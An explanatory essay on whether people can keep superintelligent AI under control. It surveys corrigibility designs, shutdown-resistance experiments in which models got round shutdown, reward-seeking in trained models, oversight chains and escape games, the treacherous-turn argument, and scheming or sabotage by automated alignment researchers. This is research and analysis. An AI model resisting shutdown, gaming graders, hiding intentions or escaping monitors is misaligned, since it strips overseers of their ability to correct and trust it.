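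They then gave the models a kind of choice that had not come up in training. In one case, a model writing a legal brief had a 65% chance of an early shutdown, when the brief would score 3, and a 35% chance of a later one, when it would score 9. The model could raise the chance of the later shutdown to 75%, but the work this took would lower the two scores to 1 and 7. Its expected score would still rise from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral model would decline, because its brief would be worse whether the shutdown came early or late.

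Alibaba's Qwen3-14B paid to influence its shutdown in 87% of its answers after ordinary training and in about 68% after the new training. For Google's Gemma 4 12B, the figure fell only from about 98% to 93%. The effect was larger on questions where there was less to gain, with Qwen3-14B's rate falling from about 71% to 45%. These figures are from October 2026, when Cullen and colleagues reran the experiments after discovering that the order of the options had partly caused some of their earlier results.

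The training clearly helped, and it hardly affected the quality of the models' work within each run. But most of the models still usually gave something up to influence their shutdown, and they were only answering questions about a fictional one. It is much harder to test whether a capable agent would behave the same way when someone was about to switch it off.

### Obedience before everything else

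In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi makes deference the machine's most important value. This is more direct than making the machine indifferent to shutdown or unsure of what people want. The machine has five separate utilities. In order of priority, they are waiting for human permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding actions that close off future options, and doing its task.

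The weights on these utilities are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for disobedience. If the task can be worth anything from −10 to +10, one set of weights that meets Nayebi's conditions is 44, 30, 22, 21 and 1. Waiting scores +1 for deference and acting without permission scores −1, so a machine that doesn't wait loses 2 × 44 = 88 points. The most it could gain in return is 85 points (44 for truthfulness, 21 for caution and 20 for the task), so it always waits.

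This avoids the problem of fully updated deference, because the machine waits for the person's decision even if it already knows what she will say and is sure she is wrong. For the same reason, it would also defer to the toddler. Nayebi proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are logically independent. A perfectly corrigible machine can do harm if its overseer approves harmful actions, so his guarantee of a good outcome requires an overseer who stops every action she can expect to be worse than switching the machine off.

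Nayebi's truthfulness utility requires every sentence to be true, but the machine could still persuade its overseer to approve its plan by telling her only the truths that favor it. The proof also assumes that the machine already has these utilities, at least approximately. If training gets them slightly wrong, the chance of a failure in a single decision stays below a fixed multiple of the error. That is reassuring if the error is small, but nobody knows how to measure it in a superintelligence, whose training examples would cover only a small part of what it could do.

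### What happens when people ask

Thorstad suspects that much of this work solves a problem people may not have. His dog does not always obey him but is no danger to him, and will drop something disgusting it wants to eat when asked. Similarly, a machine might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once somebody tells it to. The order would also be evidence of danger, because people are unlikely to call for an emergency shutdown unless they fear something terrible. A machine that cared about people even a little might then want to stop.

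Experiments offer him some support. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. As Thorstad reports, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers instructed them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

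So these 2025 models were probably confused about their instructions rather than determined to survive. That is good news about the models but weak evidence about a superintelligence with a long-term project of its own. Thorstad's dog is weak evidence too, since his owner could always take the thing out of his mouth. The argument works for a machine that cares somewhat about people, but the machine that calculates pi would treat an urgent request to stop only as a warning that someone was about to switch it off.

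### An adviser without goals

If machines resist correction because they have goals, people could try to build an adviser that has none. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used the word "oracle", as Good had in 1962, for a machine that only answers questions. People could build several oracles in different ways and compare their answers, or ask only questions whose answers they could check. But Bostrom warned that an oracle might still have the goal of answering correctly, which would give it the usual reasons to acquire computers and avoid shutdown.

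In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a design meant to avoid this. It has two parts. One produces theories that might explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is. The other answers questions using all the theories, weighted by their probability. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.7 to a theory on which a new drug works for 90% of patients, and 0.3 to a theory on which it works for 20%. It would then estimate a 69% chance that the drug will help the next patient, rather than the overconfident 90% it would get from the likelier theory alone.

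An ordinary language model learns to imitate what people write, and it can pick up their aims and their dishonesty along with their knowledge. The Scientist AI would treat a sentence such as "this drug is safe" as evidence that somebody wrote it, perhaps because the drug is safe or perhaps to advertise it. Training would reward the system for getting the probabilities right, not for what happened as a result of its answers. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm, and the action would not go ahead if the chance was too high.

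Such a system would suit Good's condition very well, because nobody would have to persuade it to help. It would answer whether a certain switch would stop a certain machine as it would answer any other question. How far people can separate answering well from pursuing goals depends on what they ask.

Even a simple forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing this month. If an oracle publishes that figure, the forecast is accurate. But if it publishes 99%, customers may rush to withdraw their money, which raises the chance of failure to 99% and makes that forecast accurate too. The 99% forecast also scores better on the usual measures, because it is nearly always close to what happens. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could therefore learn to cause bank runs. Designers can avoid this particular problem by training the oracle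 only on past data and asking it what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

It is harder to keep an adviser from acting like an agent when people ask it for a plan. To say how humans can keep a superintelligence under control, the adviser has to search for actions that would achieve this and predict how everyone would react. It can do this without wanting the result, just as a chess program can find the best move in a newspaper puzzle without any stake in the game. But an adviser that worked on a difficult plan for months would have to decide which ideas to pursue and which experiments to run, and it would start to resemble an agent with a project. People could limit it to judging plans they had thought of themselves. This would be safer, but it would give up much of what Good hoped for, since the plan they needed might be one that no human would think of.

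Someone could also turn a harmless adviser into an agent with a few lines of code. The program would query the adviser for the action most likely to make the most money, carry it out and repeat. The adviser would still have no goals, but the whole system would behave as if its goal were to make money. A Scientist AI could therefore help people who wanted to be careful, but it would not make anyone else careful.

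### Good values instead of control

Some people think the search for a controllable machine is a mistake. In their view, a superintelligence with good values would need no control, and control might even be harmful, because a dictator could take control of the machine. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* shows how close making a machine controllable can be to giving it good values. A superintelligence that could overcome every restraint would be corrigible only if it valued accepting restraint, and making it value this is "the alignment problem restated, not resolved". If engineers have to solve that problem anyway, they could give the machine good values and let it act without control.

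The usual objection is that nobody can be sure the values are good. Suppose a machine with good values does 100 points of good, one with bad values does 1,000 points of harm, and the engineers are 95% sure that theirs has good values. Without control, the machine's expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. Now suppose that control loses a tenth of the good, because overseers sometimes stop a good machine for no good reason, but prevents nine tenths of the harm. With control, the expected value is 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 100 = 80.5. On these figures, the engineers should give up control only if they are about 99% sure of the machine's values.

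They would struggle to become that sure, for the same reasons that a machine's advice is hard to check. A mistake might also be permanent. A machine that protects its values as Gandhi does would protect bad ones just as carefully, and might sincerely believe it was doing right. People also disagree about which values are good. Someone who shared all of the machine's values might be content to let it rule, but everyone else would live under a government they could not vote out.

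*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* leaves open the more hopeful possibility that a superintelligence decides for itself to stay corrigible because this keeps people's trust. But if it wants their trust only to get things done, it will stop being corrigible when it no longer needs them. A much more durable reason would be that it thinks people have a right to decide their own future. Its makers would then have given it one very important good value, but they would still want a way to stop it in case they had failed to.

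### What training produces instead

These proposals mostly assume that engineers can choose a machine's goals. In practice, much of the training of advanced models is reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often another program, scores a model's work, and behavior that earns a high score is strengthened. The grader is supposed to reward what the developers want. But a model can score well either by acquiring the developers' goals or by learning to predict what the grader will reward and doing that. As with the two reporters in the vault example, developers cannot tell from good scores which it has learned.

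Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell reward-seeking models from models that follow their developer's wishes. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. A reward-seeking model would follow the grader in both cases, while a model that cared only about what the leadership wanted would follow the leadership. The team used invented documents because models now often suspect that they are being tested, so a model might not behave normally if researchers simply told it what its grader liked.

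The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor something and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less.

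The o3 that OpenAI released had safety training, so the result does not describe it. The result also varied from task to task. But it suggests that ordinary training for capability can produce reward-seeking that nobody intended. Deliberately training a model to cheat produced much more of it. Højmark and colleagues found that beliefs about the grader shifted the behavior of the open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points, and shifted the behavior of a version that had learned to cheat on tests by 86.

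A reward-seeking model can look like a docile one. It will be honest if it predicts that the grader rewards honesty, and it may well shut down if it predicts that the grader rewards accepting shutdown. The difference appears when there is no grader, when the grader no longer has any power over the model, or when the grader can be fooled. All three may be true when someone asks a superintelligence how to control it. That person cannot reliably tell whether a convincing method is sound, so a reward-seeking machine that still sought approval would offer a convincing method whether or not it worked.

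## Would a method that works on the first machine work on the next?

Good's condition applies only to the first ultraintelligent machine. Good thought people would probably build that one in their own image, but that ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones, on principles he could not guess. A switch that cuts the power to the first machine's building, for example, would not stop a successor that runs on thousands of computers in forty countries.

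Before turning on a new machine, people could ask the previous one how to control it. But every machine in the series would have to be docile when asked, and a single hostile one could shape all the machines after it. People could also stop at the first machine, if they could keep it from improving itself and keep everyone else from going further.

Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible machine to build only other corrigible machines. A machine might try to do this and still fail, because it would have to judge a design for a mind cleverer than its own.

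### Approving a mind one cannot predict

A machine can't predict in detail what a more intelligent successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as clever as the successor. It therefore has to approve the successor on general grounds. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, called this kind of judgment Vingean reflection, after Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict a more intelligent mind. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes their paper.

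The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did something similar. They could not predict its moves. If they could have, they would have been able to play world-class chess themselves. But they knew that its code selected moves likely to lead to a win.

The usual theory of rational choice is little help here because it describes an agent that can already work out the best action for every situation it might ever face, reasoning backward from its last decision. Such an agent would have nothing to gain from a cleverer successor.

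People who build a machine are in much the same position as a machine that upgrades itself. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an agent should treat even its own future self as "just another part of the environment", so it needs as much reason to trust that self as it would to trust anything else it built.

Fallenstein and Soares studied machines that change themselves only when they can prove the change is safe. They doubted that real machines would rely entirely on proofs, but they thought proof was the best available model of reasoning in general terms.

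### Why a machine cannot vouch for its equal

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a cautious machine, M1. It has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. An ingenious but untrusted part of M1 suggests other actions, each with a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. M1 checks the proof and takes the suggested action only if the proof is valid. T is the system of axioms and rules that M1 uses.

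One day the suggestion is to replace M1 with a cleverer machine, M2, which works in the same way and also uses T. M1 cannot predict what M2 will do, but it can try to reason as follows:

1. M2 will either take its default action or take an action that T has proved to be at least as good.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever M2 does will be at least as good as its default action.
4. M2's default action is at least as good as mine, so the replacement is safe.

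Engineers could use the same argument to justify building M1. But M1 has to carry it out inside T, where the second step fails. If T could prove that whatever it proves is true, it could prove that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since T also proves that 0 is not 1, it could then prove that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. T would therefore be inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves everything, including that every suggestion is safe.

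M1 might settle for less, and trust T only about one statement, S. The logician Martin Löb ruled this out in 1955. He showed that if T proves "if T proves S, then S", T must already prove S. His argument uses a sentence, L, which says "if T proves L, then S". It runs like this, inside T:

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that T can describe.
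2. Putting these together, T proves S.
3. T trusts itself about S, so S is true.
4. We have now shown that if T proves L, then S. But that is exactly what L says, so T has proved L.
5. By the first three steps, S follows, and T has proved it.

So T can prove that a statement is true if T proves it only when T can already prove the statement itself. M1 needs to rely on T's proofs about every action M2 might take, so T would have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as M2's default. That would mean M2 could do nothing worse than its default. M1 could not use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself, so the difficulty does not depend on M2 being cleverer.

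A stronger system can, however, prove that whatever a weaker one proves is true. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on up to T₇. A machine that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. Each successor may be cleverer than the machine before it, but it reasons in a weaker system. After seven replacements the machine uses T₀, and it cannot approve another successor in this way.

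### Too much trust and too little

Giving a machine full trust in its successors would not be a good solution even if logic allowed it. Suppose a machine wants a button pressed but does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, tomorrow it will either press the button or find a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way it expects to achieve its goal, so it waits. It repeats this reasoning every day and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. A machine that uses ordinary set theory avoids the problem because Löb's theorem prevents it from proving that its future self is trustworthy, so it presses the button at once.

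Several constructions get around the obstacle, but with limitations. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems in which each can trust the next, but only about claims that people could in principle check by calculation up to any given time, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a design in which the second agent can think but not act. For a self-improving machine, this might mean limiting which parts of its own code it can rewrite. The machine would then not need to approve a successor with full powers, but the design would not give people such a successor.

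*Vingean Reflection*, a later discussion of open problems, reports that at least two constructions avoid both the obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Researchers still do not regard them as the final answer, and among other things they want a machine that can trust both its own reasoning and its successor's.

The obstacle also affects much of the standard theory of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the logics behind most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two that remain consistent.

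A more promising approach is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to prove some first results about agents that maximize expected utility. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never prefers to change how it makes decisions, so its safety properties would last.

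The theorem by Demski and colleagues depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that the agent's choices at different times never interfere with each other. They admit that the agent then trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* adds that the theorem requires the agent to know every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no designer of a cleverer machine does. Fallenstein found nearly the same paradox in a system that used probabilities, so using them does not automatically prevent procrastination.

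Demski and colleagues describe their proofs as sketches and say that such theorems have a long way to go before they yield much practical advice. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training program MATS, Demski now models human science as one learner and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second. This question is much closer to Good's but does not yet have an answer.

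Löb's theorem therefore limits what a machine can prove about its successors, but not what it can reasonably believe. Mathematicians rely on one another's proofs without proving that their shared axioms are consistent. A machine could likewise be 99% confident in its successor on the basis of tests and general reasoning. This becomes a problem over a long series of machines, which needs many such judgments in a row.

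### How errors add up

Suppose people control the first machine, which supervises a slightly more capable one, which supervises another, and so on through 50 steps. Clymer's plan for building trusted AI researchers has roughly this shape. If each step works 99% of the time and a failure at any step ruins everything after it, the chance that the whole chain works is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

or about 60%. At 99.9% per step it would be 95%, and at 90% per step about half of one percent.

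The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently. If all 50 overseers use the same test, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chain is as reliable as the test, perhaps 99%. But if the test is faulty, no later overseer will detect the fault.

It also assumes that nobody can repair a failure. If an independent check catches nine failures out of ten before the next machine takes over, only one step in a thousand fails for good, and the chance of success rises back to 95%. This works only if the failure is visible, people can undo it, and the check doesn't rely on the machine that failed. These conditions are much easier to meet while the machines are still weak.

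Errors can also build up without any step obviously failing. If a carpenter uses each board as the pattern for the next and cuts every board a millimeter too long, the fiftieth will be five centimeters too long. Using the original pattern every time would keep each board's error to a millimeter. In a chain of machines, the original pattern is what people wanted, and they can apply it directly only while they can still tell whether a machine's work is good.

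*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a test approves one bad update after another. Suppose a program has ten tasks, and the test counts how many it solves within a time limit. The original program solves all ten, but too slowly to score any points. After the first update, it solves one task in time, eight too slowly and one not at all, so its score rises to 1 even though it can now solve only nine tasks. After five such updates, it scores 5 and can solve only five tasks.

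Nobody in this example is trying to cheat. A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with one. That is sensible for slow programs, but if a machine has lost its willingness to obey in a crisis that comes once in twenty years, people may not be able to run the tests long enough to find out.

Moser and colleagues also prove that no automatic test can approve every real improvement and nothing else. Their counterexample works like the program Contrary, behaving badly if the test approves it and well if the test rejects it. A test that demands a proof of improvement can avoid all wrong approvals, but it will miss infinitely many real improvements. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, suggests requiring such proofs from programs that rewrite themselves, so that people could still prove things about the whole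 system.

*The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a way to keep using the original pattern. AI agents write mathematical proofs or scientific papers, and AI evaluators score them. A stronger evaluator can replace the old one only if it does better on trusted examples, and the system then discards the old scores. This works where people have trusted examples, such as Olympiad proofs that experts have marked, but they have no examples of a superintelligence that stayed under control.

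### What a machine wants for its successor

An overseer might also pass on something other than what people asked for. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Each version of a model learned a different answer: its parameters, the process currently running, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgments.

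The researchers then told each model that it had developed a more capable successor and asked how to configure the successor. The original models chose a successor that would follow the human operator in 96% of answers. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in 43%, 46% and 41% of answers, respectively. These versions chose to train the successor as their own continuation about as often, and in a smaller share of answers they made it obey the old model ahead of the operator. Versions that identified with their parameters or running process, which a successor could not share, still chose the operator about 85% of the time.

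The models only answered multiple-choice questions about an imaginary successor, and none of them built anything. Hao and Ho also used a small training set and trained each version only once. But the result suggests that a machine could treat its successor as itself even if no one had given it a goal of surviving. If so, a machine that had always obeyed its operators might build one that obeyed them less.

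### Breaking hard questions into easy ones

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification, a method that keeps people involved at every step. A person who cannot answer a hard question breaks it into easier ones, gives those to copies of a weak model, and combines their answers. Training then teaches a new model to give the combined answer directly. The person uses copies of the new model to answer still harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

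Suppose a person wants to know where a certain card will be after someone repeats the same shuffle 64 times. The person asks one copy of a model where the card will be after 32 shuffles, then asks another copy where a card in that position will be after 32 more. A model that can handle one shuffle can help to train a model that handles two, which can help to train one that handles four, and after six rounds of doubling the model can handle 64. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the idea on small problems of this sort, with a simple program in place of the person.

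The last model's answers depend on 127 things going right. If the first model makes one mistake in a thousand answers, and each round of training adds mistakes at the same rate, the last model will be right about 88% of the time. At one mistake in a hundred, it will be right about 28% of the time. But the person can catch many of these mistakes by dividing the question differently, such as into 16 shuffles and then 48, and checking whether the answers agree.

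Questions about control may be hard to divide into parts, because someone can check every part of a plan and still miss a danger that arises only from how the parts work together. The method therefore depends on whether people can break the question "will this machine stay under control?" into pieces that they and their models can judge reliably.

### Measuring how far an overseer can reach

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. They set language models against one another in four games. The overseer, which they call the Guard, tries to prevent the other player, Houdini, from getting away with something. They rated the players on the Elo scale that chess players use. If Houdini's rating in a game is H and the Guard's is G, the Guard wins with probability

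1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points below Houdini wins about one game in eleven. The researchers also needed a measure of general ability, and used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then estimated the chance of successful oversight when the most capable machine was 400 points above the first Guard in general ability:

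- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a sixth player who is secretly eliminating them. The estimate was 13.5%.
- In Debate, a judge reads two debaters' arguments and picks the right answer. The estimate was 51.7%.
- In Backdoor Code, a model hides a flaw in a working program, and the Guard inspects the code. The estimate was 10.0%.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens. The estimate was 9.4%.

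The Debate result is much weaker than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The estimates were lower still for larger gaps in all four games.

These figures already assume a chain of overseers with the number of steps that gives the best chance of success. Engels and colleagues found that adding steps does not always help. Suppose that skill in a game rises point for point with general ability, and that a Guard and a Houdini of equal ability are evenly matched. A single Guard 400 points below Houdini then succeeds 9% of the time. With a trusted machine halfway between them, each step succeeds 24% of the time, but both steps must succeed, which happens only 6% of the time.

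Now suppose the game gives the Guard an advantage worth 400 points. A single step succeeds 50% of the time. The chance that every step succeeds is 58% with two steps, 56% with three and 52% with four. Small steps therefore help only if overseeing is easier than escaping for machines of equal ability, and even then, adding too many steps lowers the chance of success. To reach the 99% per step in the earlier calculation, a Guard would need an advantage of about 800 points over the machine it was watching.

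Some of the games favored the Guard. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis rarely won much more than half the time against the weakest Guards, because they often failed to produce a working program. More capable Houdinis produced more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to detect. If real escape attempts also require many difficult things to go right, overseers might have a large advantage.

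But the games are poor evidence about real escapes. The researchers asked the models to play hostile roles, and in Wargames another model decided whether the AI got out. They tested single steps and calculated the results for chains of steps, although a mistake in one step might make a mistake in the next more or less likely. The models are also much weaker than today's, and none had spent months looking for a weakness in its overseer. The method may be more useful than the numbers, because engineers can use it to measure how quickly overseeing and escaping each get easier as models improve.

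### The first try that counts

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a chain of machines must contain one especially dangerous step, from machines that could not seize power even if they tried to one that could. People can survive their mistakes with the earlier machines and learn from them, but they might not get a second chance with the later one. The methods engineers have to develop on the earlier machines must therefore work on the later one.

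The later machine differs from earlier ones in at least one important way, because only it has the option of taking over. No test of an earlier machine can show what the later one would do with that option. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach to fix in space. Complicated systems often fail when first used in new conditions, so the two writers expect the control method to fail too.

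The usual reply is that the conditions will not be very new if capability grows in small steps, because the first machine that could take over will be only slightly more capable than the last one that couldn't. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepted that people would have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought they could learn from experiments and failures before it.

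But small steps do not help with a machine that is waiting for an opportunity. Suppose a bank tests a new teller by leaving him alone with $100, then $200, and so on. If he plans to steal only when he can take a million dollars and disappear, he will pass every test up to that point, however gradually the bank raises the amount. A hostile machine that understood its situation would have the same reason to behave well until it expected to win.

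So the reply also works only if some hostile machines misjudge their chances or hide their intentions badly. If people build 20 generations of hostile machines on the way to the dangerous one, and each independently has a 10% chance of revealing its aim, there is an 88% chance of at least one warning. If the chance is only 1% per generation, it is about 18%. After a warning, people would also have to find the cause, since a machine they punished for trying too early might learn to wait longer.

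Yudkowsky and Soares's argument works even if capability growth is perfectly smooth, provided that machines behave differently once they can seize power and that people cannot convincingly fake such an opportunity in a test. The argument would be much weaker if a machine's aims usually stayed the same once it could seize power and people could discover those aims beforehand, for instance by reading its internal states. It would also be weaker if people and other machines could stop any single machine from seizing power.

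Their critics' argument requires each step to be small, both in capability and compared with how much people learn between steps. If a new generation arrived every two years, engineers would have time to study a strange failure and change the next design. If machines designed a new generation every week, engineers might not understand the same failure until three generations later. This is one argument for the waiting periods that some AI developers now propose.

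## Do AI developers now rely on AI to solve the problem, and what has it achieved?

If machines will do much of the work of designing their successors, people can also use them to help keep those successors under control. Leading AI developers now plan to do this. Good imagined asking the first ultraintelligent machine how to control it, but the developers want to start earlier, with an AI near or somewhat below human level, and have it work out how to make the next one safe.

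### OpenAI's four-year plan

OpenAI committed itself to the idea in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). The company admitted that it had no way to steer or control a superintelligence. Its training methods depended on people judging a model's work, which they could not do reliably for systems much smarter than themselves. It therefore proposed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the work and align superintelligence step by step.

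OpenAI would first have to align that researcher. The company planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and to automate the search for bad behavior and bad internal processes. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to test whether its methods caught them. A new team under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike would have four years and 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. OpenAI said that solving the problem included convincing other researchers that it was solved.

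The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the rest of the team, about 25 people. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to half a dozen people who knew the team's work, it never received anything close to the promised share, and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One said that nobody had defined the promise, which could have meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

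The team published its experiments on weak models supervising stronger ones, but it never built the automated researcher. We can therefore learn very little from the team's end about whether the idea can work. We can learn more about whether a company will keep funding such a project when it could use the same chips for products.

### What the developers plan now

OpenAI still plans to use AI to work on the alignment problem. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from the same month, puts building that researcher first among the company's goals, together with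 "iterating with it on the alignment problem" and keeping people involved as AI improves itself.

The automated researcher planned in 2023 was supposed to work on alignment, but the new one would also work on making AI more capable, which would speed up the progress that alignment has to keep up with. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It also says that the benefits of automated research do not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement.

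Leike later joined Anthropic, which has since tested the idea publicly. Anthropic writes that automating alignment research is becoming more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace. The company might want Claude to "directly align its stronger successors" once it is better at this research than the best humans, a version of Good's condition in which one machine advises on the next.

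Google DeepMind puts more emphasis on supervision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, proposes using AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge alone, and using monitoring and access limits to contain the damage if a model is misaligned anyway. Using an automated alignment researcher safely would require both.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

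Carlsmith has made a detailed case for the plan. He argues that if AI speeds up capabilities work while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce, people will probably run out of time. He therefore wants to reach an "alignment MVP", Leike's term, adapted from "minimum viable product" in business. This is an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. People could still supervise it and step in when they saw a problem. Carlsmith distinguishes this from "hand-off", where people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the research is good.

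The first of his three conditions is that people can evaluate the research, which he thinks depends on the kind of research. Some work has a score, and people only need to check whether it went up. Other work is ordinary science, where experiments and proofs usually settle who is right. Conceptual work has no score, experiment or proof to settle it, so people can only think about it, as they do in philosophy, where they have a poor record of reaching agreement.

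Researchers can use scores to measure whether a new kind of training makes a model flatter its users less, and they can run experiments to find which internal process produces the flattery. Whether a machine that never flatters anyone would also stay honest when it could seize power is at least partly a conceptual question, because nobody can run that experiment and learn from a bad result.

Carlsmith proposes automating the first two kinds of work and using them to make the third easier to judge. Automated researchers could, for example, plant errors in hundreds of conceptual arguments and measure how often human reviewers found them with different kinds of AI help. They could also study how an AI's honesty on questions people can check carries over to questions people can't check. This seems sensible, but a method that finds planted errors may miss errors that nobody knew how to plant.

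His second condition concerns scheming. A scheming AI could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas, and people might mistake the poor results for honest failure. They could hope that scheming does not arise, detect and prevent it, or try to get good research out of a schemer anyway. Carlsmith finds the last option "quite scary", because people would have to rely almost entirely on checking the work itself.

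The third condition is having enough time, computing power, staff and data. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train on. Carlsmith says he has no fancy answer to this, and that people have to do the work and make time for it. The Superalignment team seems to have failed to meet this condition before it could reach the other two.

### Too weak to help or too strong to trust

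In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the plan requires a machine that cannot exist, because an AI able to solve alignment would already have to be dangerously capable. They also argue that people who do not understand the problem could not tell the AI's good solutions from its bad ones.

Carlsmith answers that an AI could match top human researchers without being superintelligent, since those researchers are not superintelligent themselves. This is true of a single copy, but developers would run a great many, and a thousand copies working around the clock put in as many hours as 4,200 people on a 40-hour week. If those copies had designed most of the safeguards, they would also know where the safeguards were weak. The objection therefore shows that an automated workforce could be dangerous well before any member of it was superintelligent, though it does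 not show that the plan is impossible.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that people are too concerned with early AIs that scheme. He thinks it more likely that an early AI will honestly produce "slop", research that looks good but is wrong, and that a developer will rely on that research to build a superintelligence.

Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that even without scheming, the plan could produce safety assessments that are convincing but badly misleading, because alignment research includes many tasks with no clear standard of success. In the version of the plan they describe, AI agents build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for each new generation of agents. People hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform them at every relevant task. To know when this has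 happened, people have to judge the agents' work on the tasks they find hardest to judge.

A bad safety case, unlike bad software, which usually crashes, may look fine until the first machine that can seize power exists, when it is too late to correct. Carlsmith and his critics mostly agree on this point, since he also expects conceptual work to be the hardest to evaluate. They disagree mainly about how much of the problem people can turn into work with scores and experiments. In 2026, several groups measured how well AI does at that kind of work and at conceptual work.

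### Nine copies of Claude

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on getting a strong model to learn well from a weak teacher, a problem the Superalignment team had studied. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and closed 23% of the performance gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on the right answers.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five more days. Each had a workspace, a forum for sharing results with the others and a server that scored its ideas. They recovered 97% of the gap. The work took a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

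The result is impressive on the original task, but it carried over only partly to others. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on programming problems, while the second-best reduced performance on programming. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company notes that it tested only one idea with a simple way of scoring, but it also says that the automated researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

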